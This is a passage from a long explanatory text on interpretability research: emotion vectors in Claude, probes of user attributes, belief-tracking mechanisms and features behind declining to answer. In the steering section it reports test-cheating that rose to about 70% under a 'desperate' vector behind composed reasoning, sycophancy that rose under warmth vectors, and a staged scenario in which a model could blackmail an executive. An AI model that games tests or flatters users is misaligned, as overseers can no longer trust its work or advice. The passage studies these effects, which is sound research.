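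The tests suggest that early layers represent the emotional associations of words, and that later layers combine these with context to represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text. The researchers didn't identify the attention heads or neurons involved, so it is still unknown how the model gets from "8,000 mg" to "terrified".

### Separate vectors for the two speakers

A reply to a frightened person shouldn't usually sound frightened, so the model needs to represent the user's emotion without expressing it as the Assistant's own. To find out how it does this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each assigned a random emotion. They then computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other participant's emotion.

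The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were much the same whether the speaker was the person or the AI. So were the vectors for the other participant's emotion. But the vector for "I am afraid" and the vector for "the other one is afraid" were almost at right angles. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model evidently has no special set of emotions for the Assistant, and uses the same two sets for any pair of speakers. (Researchers have also studied how models keep track of what different people believe.)

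Steering with a vector for the current speaker's emotion affects tone differently from steering with one for another speaker's emotion. The prompt was only "Hi, Claude." When the researchers added the current speaker's "afraid" vector, the reply was a plea for help. With the vector for another speaker's fear, the reply was reassuring and began, "Hello. You're safe." The vector for another speaker's anger produced an apology. Some other replies were close to nonsense, including a welcome to a luxury car dealership, so these vectors don't provide precise control.

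The vectors for the other speaker's emotions seem to include part of the current speaker's reaction. The vector for anger in the other speaker was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". For fear, the closest included "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "paranoid" and "afraid", and reacting in those last two ways would spread the fear instead of calming it. For nervousness, the closest were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". If this carried over into real replies, the model might respond impatiently to a nervous user such as the woman with the lump.

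The similarities were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.35 out of 1. Intense emotions in one speaker tended to go with calmer ones in the other (a correlation of −0.47), which might help a model settle an agitated conversation. Pleasantness showed no such pattern. The researchers warn that they measured relations between vectors, not observed conversations, and that the invented dialogues may have influenced the results.

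### No sign of a lasting mood

The emotion vectors in Claude represent the emotion most relevant to the next few words, so they change with the speaker and the subject. People who receive bad news, by contrast, usually stay sad for a while, even when they talk about something else. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a story. The vectors follow the character's emotions while Claude writes it, and may return to the Assistant's afterwards.

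Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They collected dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but either hid it, talked about a neutral topic, wrote a story with a different mood, or discussed someone else's feelings. They added dialogues in which the character showed the emotion openly. They trained a classifier on all of these to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% of the time for neutral topics and 71 to 83% of the time for the other kinds, compared with less than 7% for guessing.

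When the researchers ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the scores were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotion in them. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. A probe needs testing on a different kind of text because a test on held-out dialogues alone would have made this classifier look successful.

The negative result doesn't rule out a lasting mood in a form that these methods can't detect. But a transformer doesn't need one to keep its tone consistent. Attention can retrieve the bad news from an earlier token whenever it's relevant, and the model can compute a suitable tone again each time. A reply that sounds sad throughout may therefore come from the model activating the same emotion many separate times.

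While looking for hidden moods, the researchers found vectors for what they call emotion deflection. These were most active when a text implied an emotion that the speaker didn't express, such as when someone with good reason to be angry said "I am not angry". Steering with these vectors had a different effect from removing an emotion. In one test, a friend offered help to a man named David, whose grandmother had just died. When the researchers steered with the deflection vector for sadness, David's answer began, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." When they instead subtracted the ordinary vector for "sad", he was glad to see his friend and "really excited".

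Deflection also occurs in the Assistant's replies. When users called the Assistant useless or threatened to have it shut down, it usually answered calmly. During these answers, the deflected-anger vector was active but the ordinary anger vector was not. The deflected-anger vector was inactive when users described an injustice to someone else and the Assistant openly expressed disapproval.

The evidence suggests that this vector doesn't represent hidden anger. If it did, adding it should have made the model more likely to act against someone, but adding it had little or no effect in a staged test where the model could blackmail a company executive. The vector was also active on some strongly positive prompts, which the researchers can't explain.

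### Warmth, flattery and harshness

The clearest evidence that the vectors affect prose comes from a prompt about paintings. A user claims to have painted a flood six months before it happened and a particular person before meeting them. The user thinks the paintings predict the future and is now scared to paint disasters. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the normal reply with replies under steering, which adds or subtracts a vector as the model writes. At a strength of 0.1, the vector is a tenth as long as a typical residual stream at the layer where it is applied. Negative strengths indicate subtraction.

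| Steering | Response to the claim | Response to the fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attributes it to coincidence and selective memory, and suggests sealing a dated painting with a witness as a test | Calls the fear "real and worth addressing" and suggests talking to someone about it |
| "Loving", +0.1 | Suggests "extraordinary intuition" | Calls the ability a gift and recommends painting joy and healing |
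| "Loving", −0.1 | Attributes it to chance and faulty memory, and asks for proof | Doesn't mention it |
| "Calm", −0.1 | Attributes it to psychosis and false memories, with swearing | Tells the user in capitals to see a psychiatrist at once |

The reply with added "loving" is the worrying one because it looks nuanced. It hedges ("you might be painting with extraordinary intuition"), allows for both "mystery" and "meaning-making", and suits a frightened reader. A test that counted cautious words and alternative views would find little wrong with it. But it hedges the wrong claim and encourages a false belief that is already causing distress. The normal reply is less soothing but far more useful. It gives coincidence as the most likely explanation and treats the user's fear as deserving help without supporting the belief.

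These are single replies, and another run could have produced different ones. The researchers also tested a larger set of conversations in which a user criticised the Assistant's previous answer and the model could hold its position or give in. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher, with more unnecessary criticism. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also increased harshness, and its effect on sycophancy depended on how strongly the vector was added.

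So a developer who steers with these vectors can trade flattery for rudeness, but no obvious setting removes both. This doesn't show that kindness and honesty are incompatible, because this kind of steering adds the same vector throughout the reply, whereas the model's own use of the emotion changes from phrase to phrase. In another conversation, a user believed that a dead grandfather was communicating by making the lights flicker. The "loving" vector was strongly active while the reply acknowledged the comfort the user found in this, and its activation fell when the reply turned to how readily people's brains find patterns.

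A considerate person does much the same, sounding warm about the grief and plain about the lights. The normal reply to the painter was kinder than the version with less "loving" and more accurate than the version with more. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the manner of "a trusted advisor", who can disagree warmly. Emotion is only one influence on sycophancy; others include ratings that reward agreement.

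The vectors can also change what a model does without changing how it sounds. In one set of programming tasks, no honest solution could pass all the tests. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at strength 0.1, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. In the transcript they describe, the model's reasoning stayed composed. Subtracting "calm" also led to more cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A measured tone is therefore poor evidence about which emotion vectors are active, and may be a poor reason to trust a model's advice.

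### What post-training changed

To find out how post-training affects tone, the researchers used the same vectors to take readings at the colon in both the base model and the post-trained model. Post-training had made the Assistant more subdued, with less cheer and less hostility. Readings rose for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic".

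The readings for warmth changed much less. "Loving" rose from 0.028 to 0.033, while "brooding" rose from −0.014 to 0.027. "Empathetic" rose more, from 0.035 to 0.050, but it already had the highest reading of all 171 emotions in the base model. The model was therefore largely ready to respond kindly before post-training, which agrees with earlier evidence that post-training mostly selects among ways of responding the model already has. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models, which the researchers consider likely but did not measure.

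The difference is noticeable in the replies. One user had stopped talking to most people, preferred the AI to their worried family, and hoped it wouldn't suggest they talk to it less. The base model expressed concern, but also said it felt "honored" by the user's trust and wanted to preserve "our special connection". The finished model began with its concern and called the isolation a warning sign. When another user called the model basically perfect, the base model sounded flattered, while the finished model disagreed and said the praise made it somewhat uncomfortable.

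Post-training changed the emotion readings in nearly the same way on neutral questions as on emotionally difficult ones (a correlation of 0.90). This suggests that it lowered the mood of replies in general, and that the model's bluntness towards flatterers may be one result rather than something taught separately. Sofroniew and colleagues think the aim of avoiding both gushing and defensiveness could have produced this shift, but they didn't test which part of the training was responsible.

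### Replications and objections

All of this comes from one model, studied by the company that built it. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, and *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post about repeating the work on Llama 3.1 8B, notes that Anthropic didn't release its code either. Another weakness is that Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors may represent the way Claude conveys an emotion in fiction.

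The researchers checked this by comparing the vectors from stories with those from dialogues. On average, the two sets agreed fairly well on new prompts, but agreement was much lower for "loving" and "calm", perhaps because people express these emotions differently in conversation. These two vectors matter most for a considerate reply, and the researchers used the story versions for both the colon test and the painting prompt. The steering results show what these particular vectors do, but they are weaker evidence that the model has a single representation of warmth.

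Independent work has confirmed parts of the study. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude generate another 205,200 stories and computed all 171 vectors in a different model. According to *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, which makes those vectors public, the model was the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Pleasantness was again the main direction, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The direction for intensity matched human ratings only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Since this base model had not been through post-training, the arrangement must come from pretraining. But Claude wrote the stories, so the result concerns how another model represents emotion in Claude's writing.

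*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also recovered the direction for pleasantness in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, so the arrangement is probably not unique to Claude. But Sofroniew and colleagues had not found the arrangement particularly surprising, and a model could arrange emotions this way without using them to set its tone.

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some replication of the steering result. Steering towards positive emotions increased sycophancy in both Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The post also tested whether this happens because positive emotions overlap with directions for seeking approval and complying with users, and reports that those directions are not the cause. If that holds up, warmth can make a model sycophantic without any separate tendency to please.

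Hollowell's study also shows that a researcher can't confirm a vector's label just by looking at the words where it peaks. At least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors aren't necessarily wrong, since the colon before a reply carries no concept either, but it was informative because attention brings other information there.

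*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the method. Certain emotions go with certain situations, so a vector derived from stories about fear might represent danger instead. The Tylenol test can't distinguish the two, because a direction for danger would also become more active at 8,000 mg. It would also explain more simply why "terrified" rose while the user was delighted. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories' settings may have affected the vectors, but according to the critique, this understates the problem.

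The objection is sound, and it changes how we should describe the results. The "loving" vector might represent a situation, such as a conversation with a loved one, in which warm words are likely and doubts are out of place. Adding it would then give the painter a reassuring answer for a slightly different reason. The measured effect on the text would be the same, but the name would be a poor guide to how the vector behaves in untested situations.

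Researchers also disagree about the term "functional emotions". Sofroniew and colleagues use it for behaviour that depends on these vectors and resembles how a person acts under an emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the functional label goes too far. They argue that an emotion involves both interpreting a situation and reorganising how a person thinks and acts, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions.

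Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does something like the first job. But they point out that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent vector for "afraid" looks to them more like a learned concept than an emotion. They see no sign of the second job, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure and the vectors only change the output, as any other context would.

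An emotion vector could change what a transformer attends to, even though the layers always run in the same order. The weights that attention gives to earlier tokens depend on the residual stream, and the emotion vector is part of that stream. Adding the "afraid" vector could in principle make later heads draw more on the threatening parts of a message, which would resemble a narrowing of attention. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that some heads may respond to emotion in this way when the model chooses between activities, but they haven't shown it. Comparing attention weights with and without an emotion vector would test this directly. To explain tone, it is enough that the model has learned a concept of an emotion and that this concept changes its words.

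## Fitting the reader: what a model represents about other people

Claude's vectors for the other speaker's emotions represent how a reader feels. To choose reliably between "swollen gland" and the textbook term in the reply about the lump, a model also needs some estimate of what the reader knows, believes and wants. Researchers have looked for such estimates in models processing stories, where the model has to track what each character believes, and in models holding conversations, where the model may represent facts about the user.

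### Who saw the beer?

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses simple stories in which two people see different things. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Bob can see what Carla does, but she can't see what he does. A model should answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains.

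Their main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered correctly about 92% of the time on stories like this, and 95% on a simpler version in which neither character sees the other. The version with 8 billion weights scored only 9% and 35%.

In the simpler version, the large model finds what Bob believes the bottle contains in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activations that stands for "first" or "second" of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer each come first, while Carla, the cup and coffee each come second.
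2. Attention copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", whose stream then holds them next to the drink's own ID.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so attention brings their IDs to the last token before the answer, a colon. The query there matches the key at "beer", which contains the same two IDs, and the drink's ID comes back.
4. A second search, in later layers, uses that ID to find the right drink and fetches the word "beer".

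Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a reference beside the information and another where it will use that information, and attention matches the two copies. This is useful when the story comes before the question, because the model doesn't have to work out every possible answer in advance.

To test this account, the researchers copied activations between runs on paired stories, with 80 pairs per test. In one pair, the right answer was "coffee" for the first story, where it was the second drink, and "tea" for the other, where it was the first drink. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final colon from the "tea" run into the "coffee" run. After layer 56 of 80, this made the model give the other story's answer in all 80 pairs, so by then the stream held the word itself.

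Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap consistently made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the story the model was reading, so the copied stream must have held something like "the first drink" and not yet a particular word.

For the earlier steps, the paper plots a success rate at each layer instead of giving one overall figure. At layers 33 to 38, the researchers replaced each drink's stream with one from a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order, and the model answered with the wrong drink. Swapping the IDs at the characters and containers, at layers 20 to 34, also led to the wrong drink, but only if the researchers held the drinks' streams fixed. Otherwise both copies of each ID changed together and still matched.

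When one character can see the other, the model uses a third lookback. The researchers copied activations from a story in which a character could see the other's actions into one in which the character couldn't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink when they replaced the activations of the sentence about who could see whom at layers 10 to 23, or those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In between, they had to replace both, which suggests that those layers match one with the other. The lookback probably fetches the ID of the character whose actions are visible, but the researchers couldn't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

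A model would also need the first two lookbacks to answer questions that don't involve beliefs, such as who filled which container. Only the third deals with the difference between what happened and what someone knows about it. The prompt stated the rule that characters form beliefs only from what they do or can observe, and the researchers ran the swaps only on stories where the model had answered correctly.

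The same steps appeared in two other models, and preliminary tests suggest that Llama also uses them on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. But different directions carried the information in the BigToM stories, so a tool that reads beliefs in one kind of story might fail on another.

Carla had no belief about the bottle. A mistaken reader has a false belief, which a model has to keep separate from the truth in order to correct it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three models with about 7 billion weights, they found one small set of directions that holds a colour. Another set, active at the question, determines whether the model answers from Anna's belief or from reality.

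Replacing the first set had about the same effect on answers about reality as on answers about Anna's belief, with 89 to 95% of the effect carrying over. The stored colour therefore has no label marking it as Anna's belief alone, and the model distinguishes her belief from reality when it reaches the question.

Researchers can also read beliefs with simpler tools. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on attention heads in two other models of that size and could decode a character's belief separately from the true state of the story. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, even on kinds of tasks the probes hadn't been trained on.

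### The transparent bag

A model that had read enough tests about beliefs could pass a similar one without representing anyone's beliefs. This possibility is central to the dispute over whether language models have what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to track other people's mental states. In the usual false-belief story, a closed bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", so someone who finds it believes that it contains chocolate.

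To rule out memorised answers, Michal Kosinski used forty new stories, handwritten by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old child would, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

The same overview describes the best-known counterexample, which Tomer Ullman published in 2023. He made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original story but failed this version because it didn't account for how seeing the popcorn would change the person's belief. This is strong evidence because the transparent bag makes the story easier for people. It should also make the story easier for a model that tracks what the person can see, but a model that matches a familiar story to its usual answer would make this mistake.

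One reply is that GPT-3.5 is an old model. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports large gains since 2023 and attributes part of them to the greater robustness of models trained to reason before they answer. But the paper also includes two modified tasks that none of the tested models passed.

Steele and colleagues offer another reply with a better-designed test. They varied the order of events and mentioned two colours, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour or the only one. On stories about which of two painters a character had seen, the three models with 3 billion weights failed or relied on order, while three with 7 billion solved the task. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes in 60 stories each. The task is narrow, since every answer is a colour and the stories follow a few templates.

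The lookback experiments also count against simple matching. A model that had only recognised a familiar story would not be expected to answer "beer" when the swap carried over only "the first drink". This evidence is compatible with Ullman's, because a model could have a reliable mechanism for using what someone saw and still fail to work out what they saw. The restaurant stories state who can observe whom, whereas the bag story requires the model to infer from the word "transparent" that the person can see inside.

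*Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes the leading models as equal to people on many theory-of-mind tests but still prone to fail when the tests are changed in simple ways. The claim that models only recognise the standard tests now looks too strong. This weakness still matters for tact, because a reader's message may contain one unusual detail that changes what she knows.

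### A dashboard of guesses

Users rarely say what they know, so a model has to infer it from clues such as their vocabulary and the subject they ask about. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, now an old model.

Researchers had language models act out 13,900 conversations with users of a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. At the end of each conversation, they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at its last token. To steer the model, they trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, then added these probes' directions to the activations while the model answered 30 questions per attribute. They counted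 steering as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers the model had written for which kind of user; guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probes | Success of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% |

Some effects on the answers were hard to justify. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. One participant in a trial of the dashboard asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and changing the same setting shortened the trip to eight days.

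The trial had 19 participants, who could watch the probes' readings on a dashboard as they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). A reading that was wrong about the user could still match how the model was treating them. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

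The probes' high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model had formed an estimate of the user. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) points out that a probe can score well because the input reveals the answer. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text alone largely explained some of their claims, while others held up. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes detected more than the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in later layers. The steering results are better evidence because they show that the directions affect the model's answers, whatever the probes were detecting.

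Many of those role-played users also conveyed their attributes through stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) therefore controlled what users stated about themselves separately from the foods, hobbies and other topics they mentioned. They ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights.

When users gave no personal details, stereotyped topics still changed how the probes classified them. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share classified as Asian rose from zero to 24.6%. Stating an identity helped but didn't always prevent errors. When a user's hobbies fit the stereotype of another gender, the Llama probes misidentified the user's gender up to 38.6% of the time.

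Probes trained on stated facts may also miss much of what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained such probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 on prompts with explicit cues to 0.43 on natural conversations. (The researchers were trying to recover the model's own guesses about users, which need not be true.)

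The researchers' alternative starts from the model's guesses about the user, which they collected by asking it multiple-choice questions after each conversation. They then compressed its activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model given these numbers but not the conversation would give the same answers. Steering with these numbers flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction.

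The same intervention also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes. A model's estimates of a user's attributes may therefore be linked. Chen and colleagues assumed the attributes were independent when they steered, so changing the user's status on the dashboard could also have changed the model's estimate of education. How the model forms these estimates is mostly unknown. Arora and colleagues began to trace the neurons behind one of them, the gender of a user who lifts weights, but left the rest of the circuit for later work.

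### From an estimate to the wording

In the belief experiments, the model answered questions about the belief with only a drink or a colour. Holmov and colleagues likewise measured answers to questions about the user. To write a considerate reply, the model must also use its estimate of the reader to choose its words when nobody has asked for that estimate.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' results show that a model can represent a guess about a user and use it without stating it when asked. When users asked directly about their own race, gender or age, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Responses to indirect requests sometimes revealed the guess. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

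The most direct evidence on wording comes from Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They computed a direction for the user's expertise by contrasting sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences by self-described beginners. They then put 2,000 questions about 20 occupations to three small models and measured how difficult the answers were to read. Half of their measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school grade that a reader needs:

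grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text scores about 4 if it averages 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word, and about 13 if it averages 20 words and 1.8 syllables. The other half of the measure depends on sentence length and the share of words that a ten-year-old might not know.

Adding the expertise direction raised the reading level of text from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and subtracting it lowered the level, though the amounts varied by occupation. A direction like this could help determine whether a model writes "lymphadenopathy" or "swollen gland".

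The expertise direction might also just make any text sound more academic, whoever the reader is. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers gave the models CVs for an IT job and asked for a yes or no on hiring, so the difficulty of the prose played no part. Gemma 2 2B recommended about 50% of the candidates without steering, 75% when the researchers added the direction and 25% when they subtracted it. The direction therefore seems to represent competence more generally, including that of people other than the user.

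In another test, Fuentes and Mueller changed only how users described themselves. Mentions of race, gender or income shifted the readings for expertise, but the pattern differed between models. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the readings were high for low-income, Black and Hispanic users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender.

Fuentes and Mueller regard the hidden shifts as a latent bias because steering along this direction can change what a model writes. Their concern is fair, but a steering vector may push the activations much further than a mention of race does, and a small shift may have no effect on the explanation. To find out, researchers would need to steer only as far as a mention of race moves the activations and measure the text again.

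Holmov and colleagues give examples of a similar effect on open-ended requests. Rewriting the model's estimate of the user changed a film recommendation and the protagonist of a story. They also found that the user's inferred intentions could affect whether a model refused a request. Their 78% counts only answers about the user, so it doesn't measure how often advice changes.

Using an estimate well also means not always mentioning it. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct the models' stereotyped guesses by steering them towards the identity the user had stated. The group the user had stated then became the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations. But as the researchers increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more often, until they consisted only of its name. When users had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" made replies to indirect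 requests mention the stereotyped group even more often.

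## Hedging: how a model registers and words uncertainty

A reader who can't judge a medical claim for herself has to rely on the words around it. When the woman reads in the invented reply that a lump is "usually" a swollen gland, she will probably take "usually" as information about the odds. Whether she is right to do so depends on how likely the model is to be right, what its activations hold about that likelihood, and how confident its wording sounds.

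The uncertainty a model registers internally can differ from the uncertainty it expresses. If nothing in the activations distinguishes a coming mistake from a correct answer, adjusting the wording won't help. But if the activations do distinguish them and the wording doesn't reflect this, a developer could improve the hedges without teaching the model any new facts.

The wording of chat systems has often been a poor guide to their accuracy. In March 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review gave several of them excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

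Declining is the bluntest way to express doubt, and researchers have studied its internal causes in some detail.

### Names the model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They prompted two sizes of Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

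The researchers used existing sparse autoencoders to split the activations at the last token of each name into features. For each of the four kinds of name, they scored every feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names. A feature active on 90% of the unknown films and 5% of the known ones would score 0.85 for films. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four kinds, so a feature that only picked out obscure songs could not rank first. They ran the same search in reverse to find features for known names.

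In the smaller Gemma, the best known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the best unknown-name feature on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

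To test whether the features affect how often a model declines to answer, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model declined some of them. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature's direction, it declined almost all of them, and also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but the steered model invented an answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

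The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, before post-training taught it to decline. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction the model already made, and to have added the stock apologies and disclaimers that usually accompany a refusal.

### Why a familiar name can lead to a confident error

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, including one involved in declining to answer. According to a review of the paper on a personal blog, the model declines by default, as if every name were unfamiliar. When a name is familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and the model answers.

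A default like this would be efficient because a model has learned about only a small fraction of all names. It only has to recognise those names and decline to answer whenever recognition fails, so it doesn't need a way to detect each name it hasn't learned about.

But a model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, attributes invented answers to separate circuits for recognition and recall. The blog review's example is Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even when the model lacks the fact a user wants.

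An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to an error. Suppose the feature for "can't answer" has an activation of 4 unless something lowers it, and can't go below zero. A very famous name lowers it by 6 and a moderately familiar one by 4. The activation is zero in both cases, so the model is equally likely to attempt an answer. But the rest of the network might give the right answer a probability of 95% for the famous name, while the best candidate for the other name might have only 15%, with the remainder spread over dozens of alternatives.

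If the software picks the most probable token, a token with a 15% probability looks the same in the text as one with 95%. Readers don't see the probabilities, so a sentence may show no doubt unless some other part of the model has raised the logits of words like "possibly".

Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition also affects recall. In Gemma, attention heads in early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Heads in later layers then extract facts from that position and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model will answer. These later heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature at a known name made the heads attend to that name less, while adding the known-name feature increased their attention to the name.

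This makes the steering results harder to interpret. After such an intervention, a model may decline a question about a famous player partly because it can no longer retrieve the facts, and not only because its representation of its own knowledge has changed.

### Do the known-name features do this in ordinary use?

The interventions were also very strong. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, whereas the emotion vectors that changed Claude's tone were a tenth as long as the stream. An intervention this strong may trigger processes that aren't involved when the model encounters an unfamiliar name.

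Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same features in the smaller Gemma at strengths that occur on ordinary questions. They paired each question about an unknown name with a similar one about a known name, and copied the unknown-name feature's value from the first question into the second. They then calculated how much of the natural difference this reproduced:

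share reproduced = rise in declining after the copy ÷ natural gap in declining

As an invented example, suppose the model declined 10% of questions about known names and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If the copied value raised the rate for known names to 13%, it would have reproduced 3 of the 60 percentage points between them, or 5%. The actual share was also small. The model declined noticeably more often only when Che and Li pushed the feature beyond its normal range.

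One test of the known-name feature used aliases. The model answered more accurately when a question used a common name than when it used a rare alias for the same thing. If the feature were responsible for the difference, setting it to the common name's value while the prompt contained the alias should have recovered some of that accuracy, but it didn't.

The test can detect an effect, since a separately computed direction for refusing instructions had one at its natural strength. Che and Li also tried directions computed without an autoencoder, from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value made the model decline much more often, but removing it did little to stop the model from declining. In Gemma, removing the value had more effect than copying it in. Llama may have other signals that can have the same effect, while Gemma's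 direction may need to work together with others.

Che and Li cite further reasons for caution. Galeone and colleagues (2026) found that detecting an invented name and steering a model towards refusal can involve different directions. In a replication on a Qwen model, Vicentino (2026) found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration, and that ablating several made the model invent more.

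One of the original experiments, however, suggests that the unknown-name direction matters in ordinary use. When Ferrando and colleagues prevented every layer from writing along it, the model declined to answer far less often, and this didn't require an enormous push. But the intervention also removed everything else that layers write along that direction, at every token, so it doesn't isolate one feature.

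The features clearly track whether the model recognises a name, but they contribute less to declining to answer than the original steering results suggest. The circuit account is based on Claude, so it doesn't settle how much the features contribute in Gemma.

### Signs of a coming mistake

A model can know a film well and still be unsure of the year it came out, so to hedge its answers it would need a finer signal than whether it recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2B, an earlier small model. They excluded the questions it declined, which removed nearly all of those about basketball players. They then compared its activations before right and wrong answers, using the fixed tokens between the question and the answer.

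When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the best feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This signal is weak, so a warning based on it would miss many errors and flag many correct answers.

This feature was most active on news sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation" and on reports that someone's condition had not been disclosed. Pretraining text contains many statements that something is unknown, and the model may reuse what it learned from them when its own answer is doubtful.

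The model made little use of such signals when asked outright. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature at known names shifted it towards "No", and adding the known-name feature at unknown names shifted it slightly further towards "Yes". (How well models can report on their internal states is a separate question.)

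### Measuring doubt by asking again

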